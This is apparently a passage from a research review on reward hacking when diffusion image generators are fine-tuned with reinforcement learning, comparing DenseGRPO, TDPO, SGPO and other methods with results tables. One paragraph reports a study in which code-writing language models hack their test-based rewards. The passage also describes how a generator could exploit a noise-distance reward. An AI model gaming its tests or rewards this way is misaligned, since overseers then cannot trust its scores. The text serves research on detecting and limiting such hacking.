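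Images can also become too similar while each one still looks good. Chen and colleagues call this preference mode collapse and trace it to biases in the reward model. HPSv2.1, for example, gives high scores to smooth, glossy images, even when the prompt specifies a different style. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, measures the loss of diversity with 3,200 prompts that specify different identities, styles, layouts or tones, for which a collapsed generator still produces similar images.

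### Whether denser feedback makes hacking worse

Step rewards could make these flaws easier to exploit, because they give the generator more precise information about how to raise the score. DenseGRPO offers some evidence. It evaluates its images on scores not used in training. DeQA rates technical image quality, and UnifiedReward rates both quality and match to the prompt.

| Training reward | Method | DeQA | Aesthetics | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
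|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.06 |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.18 |
| | DenseGRPO | 3.83 | 5.33 | 1.02 | 3.03 |
| Text accuracy | Flow-GRPO | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.17 |
| | DenseGRPO | 4.02 | 5.31 | 0.91 | 3.12 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.38 |
| | DenseGRPO | 4.06 | 6.35 | 1.41 | 3.39 |

The largest loss occurred when GenEval was the reward. DenseGRPO scored 0.97 on GenEval, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO, but its DeQA score fell four times as far below the untrained model's as Flow-GRPO's did. With PickScore as the reward, DenseGRPO again had a lower DeQA score than Flow-GRPO, but it did better on aesthetics and ImageReward. Both measures, like PickScore, reflect what people find attractive, so part of the improvement may come from shared biases.

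Deng and colleagues attribute the decline to the precision of their rewards, which helps the generator learn but may also help it overfit the reward model. Their results don't isolate this cause, because DenseGRPO also changes the sampler's noise and its models moved slightly further from the original generator. Their adaptation of CoCA, which redistributes the final reward among steps, reached a DeQA score of 3.92 with GenEval, between the other two methods. That fits their explanation, but all the runs had the same number of training iterations and ended at different rewards, so a fairer test would compare image quality at the same GenEval score.

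More detailed rewards don't always increase hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares two rewards for language models that write code, one for passing every test and one that gives partial credit for the share of tests passed. With partial credit, hacking spread slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the models ended up hacking about equally often. The paper suggests the delay arose because partial credit raised the average reward, so early hacks stood out less. Both rewards score finished programs, so the experiment provides little evidence about rewards for intermediate steps.

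### The case against repeating the final reward

Some researchers hold the opposite view, that hacking comes from giving every step the same final reward. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, made an early version of this argument. They proposed TDPO, which gives each step its own reward:

step reward = final reward − a critic's prediction of the final reward from the current state

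This is much like the credit Liang and colleagues later used, so it makes the signal less noisy without changing the goal of training.

Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward and tracked how its scores on other rewards changed as the training reward rose. At the same training reward, their method, TDPO, scored higher on the other rewards than DDPO, which gives every step the final reward. A variant, TDPO-R, periodically resets the critic's active neurons, those that respond to its inputs, and scored higher still. Surprisingly, resetting the inactive neurons instead made overoptimization worse.

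*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng et al., 2026) goes further and argues that repeating the final reward encourages shortcuts that raise the accumulated reward without improving the image. But every copy rises and falls with the final reward, so a generator can't raise their sum without raising the final reward itself. A weaker version of the argument is more plausible, in which noisy credit assignment makes the generator drift further from its starting point for the same gain in reward.

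Their method, stage-guided per-step optimization (SGPO), uses a different reward in each of three stages:

- **Early:** the squared distance between the current latent and the starting noise, with a weight that grows as the noise falls.
- **Middle:** the final reward, plus a bonus for changes in the predicted image that improve its match to the prompt.
- **Late:** a penalty for differences between the predicted image and the original generator's output for the same prompt.

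The middle stage begins when the signal-to-noise ratio settles, and the late stage when the predicted image's match to the prompt stops changing much.

To compare several methods fairly, Yan and colleagues used each to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 until the aesthetic score was close to 6. In the table, FID measures the distance from a reference set of images (lower is better), and LPIPS measures how much the images differ from one another (higher is better). DPOK adds a KL penalty to keep the generator close to the original model.

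| Method | Aesthetics | FID | LPIPS | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.51 | – | 0.646 | 0.916 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 95.2 | 0.601 | 0.897 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 63.3 | 0.643 | 0.793 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 101.4 | 0.517 | 0.676 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 49.4 | 0.653 | 0.998 |

SGPO did best on all three measures it wasn't trained to improve. However, its late stage rewards similarity to the original generator. The table gives no FID for the untrained model, which suggests that FID was computed against that model's images. If so, SGPO was trained on something close to what FID measures. DPOK, which also pulls toward the original model but repeats the final reward, closed about 70% of the FID gap between DDPO and SGPO.

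TDPO gives every step a different reward, yet it had the worst FID, diversity and ImageReward score, which is evidence against the theory that repetition is to blame. The ImageReward result also conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that TDPO did better than DDPO on ImageReward after training on aesthetics. The two comparisons use different setups, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

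In an ablation with PickScore as the reward, the middle stage alone produced most of the improvement in aesthetics. Adding the late stage to the other two raised the prompt-match score from 0.241 to 0.244. There was no control run that repeated the final reward and added the late-stage penalty at every step. Without that run, the evidence supports staying close to the original model more than it supports dividing the process into stages.

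The early-stage reward could even introduce a new exploit. On the straight path between image and noise, the squared distance from the starting noise is (1 − t)²·‖x₀ − ε‖². This distance grows as sampling proceeds, regardless of the image's content, and at any t it tends to be larger for latents with extreme values. A generator could therefore increase its reward by producing extreme latents instead of better images.

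*PAST* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a second method from the same research group, adds this distance to the final reward at every step as an intrinsic reward, meaning one that doesn't come from the task. A small network estimates how clean the current state is. As the state gets cleaner, the intrinsic reward shrinks and a KL penalty grows. These safeguards limit the possible exploit but leave it open at high noise, where the distance has the most weight and the penalty is weakest.

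### Remedies and their costs

A KL penalty slows hacking, but it doesn't correct the reward. Liang and colleagues found similar shortcuts in runs with and without one once the runs reached similar rewards. The SGPO comparison partly supports this, since DPOK stayed much closer to the reference images than DDPO did but had a lower ImageReward score. Chen and colleagues add that the penalty's strength needs a lot of manual tuning and that training takes longer.

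Training on several rewards at once works better when their flaws differ. When Liang and colleagues trained only on GenEval, the requested objects appeared, but backgrounds became simple or vanished. Adding HPSv2.1 restored richer scenes. They gave the critic a separate output for each reward because a single shared output slowed learning. The next table shows the trade-off on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In the "alone" rows, each figure comes from a model trained only on that reward.

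| Method | Rewards | GenEval | HPSv2.1 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Alone | 96.2% | 0.360 | 0.301 |
| | All three | 77.1% | 0.339 | 0.280 |
| Critic | Alone | 97.6% | 0.364 | 0.303 |
| | All three | 92.4% | 0.313 | 0.277 |

The critic kept most of its GenEval accuracy but lost more on HPSv2.1 than GRPO did. Some of the loss may only reflect slower learning, since the three rewards shared a training budget. Liang and colleagues also found that using several rewards delays hacking but doesn't prevent it, so they still recommend stopping early. Zhang and colleagues point out that early stopping depends on someone inspecting the images, which is hard to do at scale.

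Chen and colleagues instead try to correct the reward model's bias with a method called D²-Align. HPSv2.1 scores an image by comparing its embedding with the prompt's, so D²-Align learns a shift in the prompt embedding that raises the scores of the frozen generator's images. It then trains the generator using the shifted embeddings. This probably works partly because it favors images the original generator already makes. Chen and colleagues report better quality and diversity than with earlier methods, but the correction requires an extra training stage and access to the reward model's embeddings.

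The most direct protection against exploits that depend on intermediate scores is to base the final judgment on the finished sample. A method can then use early scores only to discard candidates, or only as a baseline to subtract from the final reward, though this makes credit assignment noisier. It doesn't prevent glossy pictures or duplicated limbs that the final reward model scores highly. Detecting those requires metrics that are not used in training, such as DeQA in the DenseGRPO experiments, or people looking at the images.
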